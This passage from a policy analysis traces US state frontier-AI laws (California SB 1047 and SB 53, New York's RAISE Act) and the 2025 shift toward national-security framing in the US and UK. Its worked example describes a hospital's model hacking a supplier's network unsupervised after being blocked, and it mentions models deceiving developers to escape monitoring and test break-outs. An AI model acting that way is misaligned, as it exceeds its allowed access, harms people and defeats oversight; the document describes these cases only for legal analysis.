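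According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had signed the extinction statement and asked the US Senate for licensing rules, a stricter measure than anything in SB 1047. OpenAI's opposition suggests that a leader's signature on a warning is a poor guide to how the company will treat a particular bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) noted that descriptions of the bill ranged from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and argued that possible misrepresentations of its text had influenced the final amendments.

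### The veto

The Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and both chambers passed the final text in the last days of August. Newsom vetoed it, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) he agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford "to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. In Roe's terms, the legislature accepted both the identification of the threat and the mobilization against it, while the governor accepted only the identification.

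He gave two main reasons. First, the bill covered only large models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous, so it might give the public "a false sense of security". Second, it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for something risky. He wanted a solution based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

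Newsom also contrasted the bill with his earlier action on present harms. In the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks", and he listed deepfakes, misinformation, online privacy and disruption at work among the dangers he said the legislature had rightly addressed. This is crowding out in reverse, because a governor used laws on present harms to help justify rejecting a law on distant harms.

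Some of the bill's supporters took the veto very badly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it was over until "either we are so back, or it is over for humanity".

### What survived in SB 53

Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models. One of its leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had argued publicly against SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The Senate had already passed Wiener's SB 53 by 37 to 0, when the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he used the report to add duties for developers.

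The table compares the vetoed bill with the law that Newsom signed, as it stands in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Measure | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
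| Safety plan | Written before training, published with redactions, and good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Published "frontier AI framework" that describes the developer's own approach, which it must then follow |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Included | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped; the framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors |
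| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Assessment before such use | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
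| Customer checks at computing clusters | Required | Dropped |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded |

Legislators kept most of the duties to publish or report and dropped most of the duties that would have limited what developers could do with their models. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

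Audits lasted longest of the measures that were dropped. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. By the committee's September analysis, the audits, whistleblower protection for contractors and a maximum penalty of $10 million had all been removed in response to opponents' concerns. Anthropic, trade unions and civil society groups supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represents technology companies, still opposed it.

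SB 53 did not address Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. It has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so it reaches fewer companies. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law. If model size had been Newsom's main concern, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. The bill's much lighter duties and its basis in his own experts' report better explain why he signed it.

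The language had also changed. The committee's staff had opened with a letter about extinction in 2024. In July 2025 they opened with the possibility that a frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic", followed by the "evidence dilemma", in which rules based on limited evidence may be useless but waiting for more evidence may leave legislators too late to act. They quoted Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, mentioning "existential risks", but only in a passage about chatbots so persuasive that people can no longer hold a sensible conversation on the subject.

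This history gives the legitimation hypothesis mixed support. Legislators passed the stronger bill, SB 1047, in the year when the committee quoted extinction warnings at length. Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and without it there would have been no veto, no expert group and probably no SB 53. But California enacted a frontier-risk law only after its supporters had shifted their emphasis from extinction to evidence and disclosure. The language and the duties changed together, so the record can't establish which change led Newsom to sign. The change in duties seems more likely, since he had never disputed the warnings.

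### "Catastrophic risk" from draft to statute

SB 53 used "catastrophic risk" where SB 1047 had used "critical harm". The July 2025 draft defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of a very large toll from an event "involving a dangerous capability", and listed the dangerous capabilities in a separate clause. In September, legislators deleted the term "dangerous capability" and moved its list into the definition of "catastrophic risk". The committee had made the same kind of change to SB 1047 a year earlier, when it merged "hazardous capability" into "critical harm".

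| Element | Draft of July 2025 | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion, to property; a fall in share values does not count |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The same |
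| Cyberattacks | Carrying out an attack or assisting in one | Carrying out an attack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Evading the control of the developer or user | The same |
| Exclusions | None in the definition | Publicly available information, lawful federal activity, and harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute |

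Summaries of the statute disagree about the structure of its definition of catastrophic risk. *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the toll of deaths or damage, the weapons, the crimes and the loss of control as four alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, a model that escaped its developer's control for an hour and harmed nobody would pose a catastrophic risk.

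The statute's wording rules this out. It first sets the toll, at over 50 casualties or over $1 billion in losses, and then limits it to harm "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The list of behaviours comes after those words, so the behaviours are an additional condition:

- Statute: (more than 50 casualties **or** more than $1 billion in damage) **and** (weapons help **or** autonomous cyberattack or crime **or** evading control).
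- Mistaken summary: more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage **or** weapons help **or** autonomous cyberattack or crime **or** evading control.

The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's activity must materially contribute to the harm. Summaries commonly leave out serious injuries and the list of behaviours, as the Assembly committee's September synopsis did when it described catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

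### One incident under the definition

Suppose a hospital group uses a frontier model to run its computer systems without supervision. When the model is blocked from some data it needs, it breaks into a supplier's network and disables a system that several hospitals share. Twenty patients die and 35 suffer serious injuries.

1. The toll is 55 people, counting deaths and serious injuries together, as the wording suggests. It passes the threshold, so the amount of damage doesn't matter.
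2. All the casualties result from one outage, which is a single incident.
3. The model carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which is one of the listed behaviours.
4. The developer supplied the model that did it. If its own tests had shown the model hacking its way around obstacles, it could hardly call the risk unforeseeable.
5. No exclusion applies.

The developer should therefore have addressed this risk in its framework. After the outage, it must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and if patients are still in danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

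Small changes to these facts would change the result. If a human hacker had directed the model at every step, the 55 casualties would fall outside the definition, because the attack would have had meaningful human oversight and involved no weapon on the list. The July draft would have covered the attack as assistance in a cyberattack. If two outages a month apart had each caused 30 casualties, the developer could argue that neither reached the threshold. The July draft would probably have covered these too, as a course of conduct. If the model had broken into the supplier's network without hurting anyone or causing much damage, it would meet the condition on behaviour but not the one on casualties and damage.

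Overall, the drafting narrowed the term. Only the halving of the casualty threshold broadened it, and the committee did not explain that change in its list of amendments. The definition is not an example of concept stretching in Sartori's sense, because the lower threshold is still an exact number and the statute passes his test of what a term excludes. It excludes biased hiring software, mass unemployment, a year of suicides linked to chatbots and the gradual social collapse that worries Kasirzadeh, because none of these is a single incident of the listed kinds.

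Someone who hears that California regulates "catastrophic AI risk" may imagine a danger to civilisation, but the legal threshold is much lower. The crash of one full airliner kills more people than the statute requires. This low threshold helps to explain why people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI could support the same text.

The legislature also wrote a separate definition of catastrophic risk for the whistleblower protections. It refers to "foundation models" (general-purpose models of any size) instead of frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer may therefore be protected when reporting a danger from one of its smaller models, even though the developer does not have to cover that model in its published framework.

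### New York's ban and its replacement

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill introduced in March 2025 included independent audits and whistleblower protection, but legislators removed both before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The text they passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the strongest measure, which barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model committing a crime with no meaningful human intervention. Penalties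 were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The sponsors presented the bill as a product safety measure. In a New York State Senate press release, Gounardes called it the kind of safeguard people would expect of "any company working on a potentially dangerous product". The release also mentioned catastrophic risks, but attributed them to AI "in the wrong hands".

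Hochul objected, as Newsom had, to the burden on developers. She wrote in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session. Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, and for a while neither side would compromise, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders won some improvements, and she signed the bill in December 2025. She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

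The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the June text and copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* calls the two definitions identical. The amended law drops the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. It now bars a large developer from deploying a model in the state only until the company has filed a disclosure statement with its address, owners and contact details and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

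New York widened the definition itself. The number of casualties fell from 100 to just over 50, and the definition now also covers models that evade control. When another person inflicted the harm, the June text required the developer's activities to have been a "substantial factor" in it, and the person's conduct to have been a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of those activities. The final law requires only that the developer "materially contribute". Legislators broadened the definition while cutting what a developer must do about the danger, and a wide definition does little when the main duties attached to it are to publish and report.

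New York remains stricter than California in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. In a statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states and said the federal government was lagging behind. The federal government was by then trying to override state AI laws.

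In both states the legislature approved the strong measure and the governor rejected it. Newsom began his objections by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Governors are held responsible for the whole state's economy, while most legislators are not, and this may affect whether such bills become law more than how frightening the warnings are.

### Laws on present harms in the same sessions

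If extinction warnings crowd out laws on present harms, California and New York are good places to look for the effect, because few legislatures spent as much time on frontier risk. The table lists the main AI laws on present harms that each state enacted in the session when it passed a frontier bill.

| Session | Frontier bill | Present-harm AI laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | SB 1047, vetoed | Election deepfakes (AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839); sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse images (SB 926, SB 981, AB 1831, SB 1381); copies of performers' voices and faces (AB 1836, AB 2602); labels on AI content and disclosure of training data (SB 942, AB 2013); AI in health insurance and messages to patients (SB 1120, AB 3030); personal data held in AI systems (AB 1008) |
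| California, 2025 | SB 53, signed | Companion chatbots (SB 243); chatbots that pose as health professionals (AB 489); deepfake pornography (AB 621); police reports written with AI (SB 524); labels on AI content (AB 853); price-setting software (AB 325); no defence that the AI acted on its own (AB 316) |
| New York, 2025 | RAISE Act, signed and then rewritten | Companion chatbots; disclosure of prices set with personal data; a ban on rent-setting software that helps landlords coordinate; labels on synthetic performers in advertisements; consent for digital copies of dead performers |

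This list, which is not exhaustive, includes fourteen California laws from 2024, seven from 2025 and five New York laws. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen new AI laws in California in 2025, including SB 53. Both states passed more than one kind of AI safety law, which contradicts the simplest version of the crowding-out hypothesis, that a legislature has room for only one kind. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2655 and AB 2839, the two strictest laws on election deepfakes, on grounds of free speech and the federal protection of online platforms, which were unrelated to frontier models.

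The bills that failed are harder to assess. California's main bill against discrimination by automated decision systems, AB 2930, died at the end of the 2024 session, and legislators held its successor, AB 1018, over in 2025. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote both bills and chaired the Assembly committee that quoted the extinction statement with approval. She kept working on both issues, though she would have been an obvious candidate to drop discrimination in favor of extinction risk. Business groups opposed her anti-discrimination bills, as they had opposed SB 1047.

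In October 2025 Newsom also vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted the use of AI in decisions to discipline and fire workers, and AB 1064, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, calling both too broad. He treated present and future harms in much the same way, signing disclosure requirements and narrow prohibitions and vetoing the broadest restrictions. A governor worried about the cost of regulation would do this whether or not anyone had mentioned extinction.

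Colorado offers the best evidence that SB 1047 hurt AB 2930's chances by competing for attention. Colorado's legislature had no frontier-model bill before it in 2024, and that May it passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, the kind of law that failed in California. But legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, after companies complained about the burden. California might have passed AB 2930 in a session without SB 1047, but the opposition to such laws in both states suggests otherwise.

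### SB 53 since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the public can see little of how it has worked. Developers send incident reports and summaries of their internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services, and the statute exempts both from public-records requests. From January 2027 the office must report anonymised totals each year, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. By then the Department of Technology must also advise whether the definitions of frontier models and developers need updating.

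Until those reports appear, outsiders can judge the law mainly by what developers post on their own websites. This is weak evidence because SB 53 sets no standard for the content of a framework. It penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. The working group's support for independent audits mattered because audits would have let someone outside the company check whether it kept its promises. MultiState expects AI safety advocates to keep pushing for an audit requirement in both states.

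The September amendments narrowed the set of incidents that AI developers must report in California. The July 2025 draft would have made a developer report any loss of control that caused financial damage. The statute instead recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, a third requires that a catastrophic risk has led to harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If nobody was hurt in the test break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the companies had to report them only if they fell into the fourth category. New York copied the four categories, so from January 2027 a similar break-out could go unreported there too.

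## The move away from existential language in 2025

California and New York wrote catastrophic risk into law in 2025, when the American and British governments largely stopped warning about threats to humanity. In January President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about safety, and that week Britain removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. The United States renamed its own institute in June.

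The move away from existential language looks like desecuritization, but there was little to desecuritize because no legislature had accepted the extinction warnings as grounds for an emergency measure. Officials who stopped speaking of a danger to humanity tended to speak of a danger to the nation instead, which Hansen calls replacement.

### The White House and the Paris summit

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, his first day in office. The order's reporting duty was the closest thing to an exceptional measure that the warnings of 2023 had produced in Washington, so its removal is the clearest act of desecuritization of the year. Of Hansen's forms of desecuritization, it best fits silencing, because Trump did not otherwise address the fear that a model might deceive the people in charge of it. Three days later he signed a new order that made American dominance in AI the aim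 of federal policy, which began the form Hansen calls replacement.

In Paris on 11 February, Vance said his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also advised politicians to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, since the rules may protect the company. Kayser-Bril shares this suspicion of AI executives but wants stricter rules on present harms, while Vance wanted fewer rules of most kinds.

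Vance never raised the possibility that AI could escape human control, and instead described threats from governments. He said hostile foreign powers had used AI for censorship and surveillance, and that a country that bought their technology was chaining itself to an "authoritarian master". He promised to keep American AI and chips away from those powers. He did not name China, though his examples of cheap, subsidised exports were security cameras and 5G equipment.

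More than 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's declaration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The United States and Britain did not, although both had joined China in signing a declaration at the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, that warned of possible catastrophic harm from advanced models. Britain complained that the Paris declaration did too little to address the harder questions of national security, so its refusal does not show that it had lost interest in AI's dangers.

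### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, would become the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

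Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had always focused on security. But when Rishi Sunak set it up as prime minister in 2023, he promised it would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told the newspaper it was unclear whether anyone in government still had a plan for such harms.

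Ten days later, Kyle (2025) answered in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his own department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems are trustworthy) and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Challenge was a grant competition that had started in 2023, so it was not a replacement for anything the institute had done.

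The list of concerns suggests that a national-security framing excludes harms with no criminal behind them. Timing had little to do with it, because fraud and child abuse images are present harms and both are on the list. A biased hiring system usually belongs to a lawful employer who meant no harm, so a security agency has nobody to catch. Loss of control has no human culprit either, and the press release did not mention it. Kyle did raise it in his letter to the committee, citing the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them.

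The British case is evidence against the critics' usual crowding-out argument, that talk of extinction would push bias off the agenda. Bias was in the institute's remit in 2023, when such talk was at its peak, and left it when ministers shifted their focus to crime and national security. The critics can fairly reply that Kyle justified the change by the need to study "the most serious risks", and that they object to ranking harms by severity. Still, the immediate cause was a security framing that did not mention extinction. Because bias had never been a security issue, its removal was the kind of silencing that troubles Hansen.

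The United States made a similar change on 3 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as an excuse for censorship and regulation, but he kept it as the standard for the center's tests. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess rival countries' AI systems and resist what Lutnick considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

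Lutnick's statement mentions neither bias nor loss of control. It does say that an AI system might behave covertly and maliciously, but only when discussing systems made by adversaries. The researchers who raised the alarm in 2023 had worried about that behaviour in any sufficiently capable model, including American ones. This is the year's clearest example of existential language being replaced, because Lutnick kept part of the earlier concern but applied it only to foreign systems.

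Some safety advocates were relieved. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, and credited support from both parties (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Neither institute had a statute of its own, so ministers could announce a new remit without a vote.

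### The vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. On 3 June, Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat from Oregon, attacked the clause in a speech supporting a bill against discriminatory algorithms. He said the clause was nearly 300 pages into the budget bill (Congressional Record, *AI Civil Rights Act*, 2025).

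Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the ban the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and named White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks among its supporters. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to a $42 billion broadband programme, so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive its subsidies.

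Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, such as those protecting children and performers, according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the exemptions were too weak and that the text would damage thousands of lawsuits against social media companies, according to the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She and Cantwell then moved to delete the whole provision, and the Senate did so by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July.

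The moratorium's opponents gave reasons unrelated to human survival. Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presented the vote as protection for Tennessee's artists and children. On the Senate floor, Blackburn also argued that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or digital copies of performers while the states had acted. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. State officials were defending their own powers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

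Senators were more divided than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted to delete the clause once the deal had collapsed. Even so, the vote counts against a strong claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the arms-race argument. The paper says that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". OpenAI and Google had both used that argument in their advice to the White House. The Senate resisted it when the laws at stake protected constituents whom senators could name.

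None of Hansen's forms fits the vote well, because the senators treated AI as a consumer issue throughout and were not taking it off a security agenda. But their vote also protected frontier-risk legislation. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act weeks earlier, and SB 53 was moving through California's. The compromise exempted laws on children and performers but not frontier-risk laws, which nobody in the negotiation championed. Those laws survived because senators thought the protection for children was inadequate. Trippenbach and colleagues had suggested that anger about present harms might lead to measures against catastrophic ones, and in this case it at least left states free to pass them.

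### The December order

The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from a federal guide to managing AI risk, which paralleled the British decision on bias. In the autumn, Republican leaders in Congress tried and failed to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

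On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband money. An order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal statute that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. A draft of the order that leaked in November had criticised SB 53 as a response to mere speculation about catastrophic risk. The signed version instead singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

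The order justified all this by citing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, another case of replacement. The administration did not treat the new threat very consistently as a matter of survival. In the same week, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI models. A government that believed the nation's survival depended on winning would be unlikely to supply its rival. The language of rivalry seems to have worked better as an argument against state regulation than as a guide to trade policy.

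Eight days after the order, Blackburn published the outline of a bill to turn it into law. She promised a single national rulebook that would protect children and creators while winning "the global race for AI supremacy" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She had opposed the moratorium because it removed state protections without replacing them. In the outline, she accepted the goal of overriding state laws but sought federal protections in return.

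### Which frontier-risk measures survived

| Measure | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report training and safety tests to the US government | In force under Biden's order | Revoked |
| US government tests of new models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements, focused on weapons, cyberattacks and foreign systems |
| British government tests of new models | Voluntary | Voluntary, with more work on crime and none focused on bias |
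| EU duties on models with systemic risk | Adopted but not yet in force | In force since August, with fines to follow in 2026 |
| California | SB 1047 vetoed | SB 53 signed |
| New York | No law | RAISE Act signed, with amendments agreed |

The only binding federal duty disappeared, while voluntary testing for weapons and cyberattacks continued under both governments. Yet there were more binding frontier-risk measures at the end of 2025 than at the start. This is evidence against the view that such laws need existential language to pass. The evidence is weaker if the language affects laws after a delay, because EU negotiators settled their duties in 2023 and SB 53 grew out of the fight over SB 1047. The language also persisted in Congress, where Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September to make developers submit advanced systems to federal tests, including tests for loss of control,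 but it did not pass.

### Sears on humanity and the nation

Nathan Sears, the political scientist whose essay on existential security came up earlier, offered an explanation for why warnings on behalf of humanity give way to warnings on behalf of the nation. His dissertation, finished shortly before he died in March 2023, asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to the whole species. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, reproduces its abstract. Sears argued that because no world authority can act for humanity, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. They may agree if they see the threat as one to humanity, but if each thinks first of its own survival, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared threat. He called the result macrosecuritization failure. His case studies were the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological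 Weapons Convention and AI.

Atomic energy is the clearest example of the process. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the veto kept. Either sequence would have left one side exposed and forced to trust the other. On 1 August, during the talks, President Harry Truman signed a law that restricted the sharing of nuclear information even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

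Sears named three conditions that determine which course states take: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic actors have over the state, and what leaders believe about threats. The events of 2025 fit all three. The contest between the United States and China was unsettled, the AI industry had access to the White House, and the new president cared about dominance. One weakness of the theory is that it can fit almost any change of government, because leaders' beliefs are among its conditions. A simpler explanation would be that one party won an election and kept a promise to repeal its opponent's order.

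The longer pattern also has rival explanations. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) agree that attempts to securitize nuclear weapons and climate change as threats to all humanity have failed. But they look for the cause in ideas about time, since a speaker who warns of extinction asks people to think of humanity's time as finite.

### The case for speaking of the nation

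Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Sears with respect but think national framing can do some good. A government that fears a biological attack at home might require developers to block help with biological weapons, which would make every other country safer too. It might make companies protect their model files so that China cannot copy them, and terrorists would also find the files harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also argue that states can act alone before they act together. The United States gave up its biological weapons for reasons of national security in 1969, and the treaty banning them followed in 1972. The example is weaker than it seems, because the treaty had no means of inspection and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

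Some of the people who had warned of extinction adopted the strategy in 2025. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that AI's dangers are best dealt with through "a national security lens". They mainly propose deterrence, in which each great power knows that rivals will sabotage any project that threatens to give it a decisive advantage. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, points out that this would also hold back superintelligent systems everywhere, as campaigners worried about extinction want. It would do so by inviting attacks on laboratories. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list a pre-emptive strike on a rival's data centres among the worst results of national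 securitization, along with a faster race and less caution.

An emphasis on national security need not mean lax standards. Khlaaf and Myers West note that American nuclear researchers devised the first formal methods of risk analysis at the height of the Cold War, and argue that weak testing of military AI harms the United States itself. On this view, the problem in 2025 was that officials treated national security as a matter of moving quickly.

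Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect national framing to help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which threaten every state. CAISI's remit covered cyberattacks and biological weapons through voluntary agreements with developers. Work on loss of control should be the easiest to justify on national grounds, since a country whose own model escapes is likely to be among the first harmed. Lutnick left it out of CAISI's remit, and Britain's commitment to study it rested on a paragraph in a minister's letter.

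## The UK Parliament, December 2025 to November 2026

Labour came to power in Britain in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. It repeated the promise in that month's King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans to pass. By the end of 2025 ministers had published neither a bill nor a consultation. A group of British MPs and peers took up the language of extinction while officials in Washington were dropping it. By September 2026 the group had introduced a bill in Parliament to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every intellectual task.

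The British record is also a closer test of crowding out than the American or European ones. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the ban, chaired the committee that called that same month for a broad law against the harms AI already causes.

### The Westminster Hall debate of 10 December 2025

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a 90-minute debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs discuss issues without voting on them. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he had help from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced models (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). He promised to cover "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world". On the last, he quoted Bengio, Russell, the 2023 extinction statement and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI and who puts the existential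 risk above 50 per cent. Mohamed said AI might "cause the end of our species".

His requests were milder than his warning. He asked for a cross-party AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI. He named the EU, California and New York as models, and praised New York for its rules on bias in automated decisions, which do not address extinction risk. Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was the only speaker to ask for a ban. He wanted Britain to bring the United States, China and the EU together to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could control it.

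Talk of extinction did not push present harms out of the debate, even though most backbenchers had only three minutes each. Fifteen members made speeches before the minister replied, and twelve of them described specific present harms. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, worried both about models that nobody fully understands and about AI that suggests lower freelance rates to women than to men. Jim Shannon spoke of scammers who clone the voices of relatives, and Emily Darlington of a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a live electrical wire. Mohamed himself discussed fraud, lost jobs, energy use and chatbot users with psychotic symptoms before he turned to extinction.

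The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, answered the existential argument as Vance had in Paris, by emphasising a threat to the nation instead of one to humanity. He thought it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to suppose that hostile states would observe international protocols on AI, and wanted Britain to develop its own capabilities quickly.

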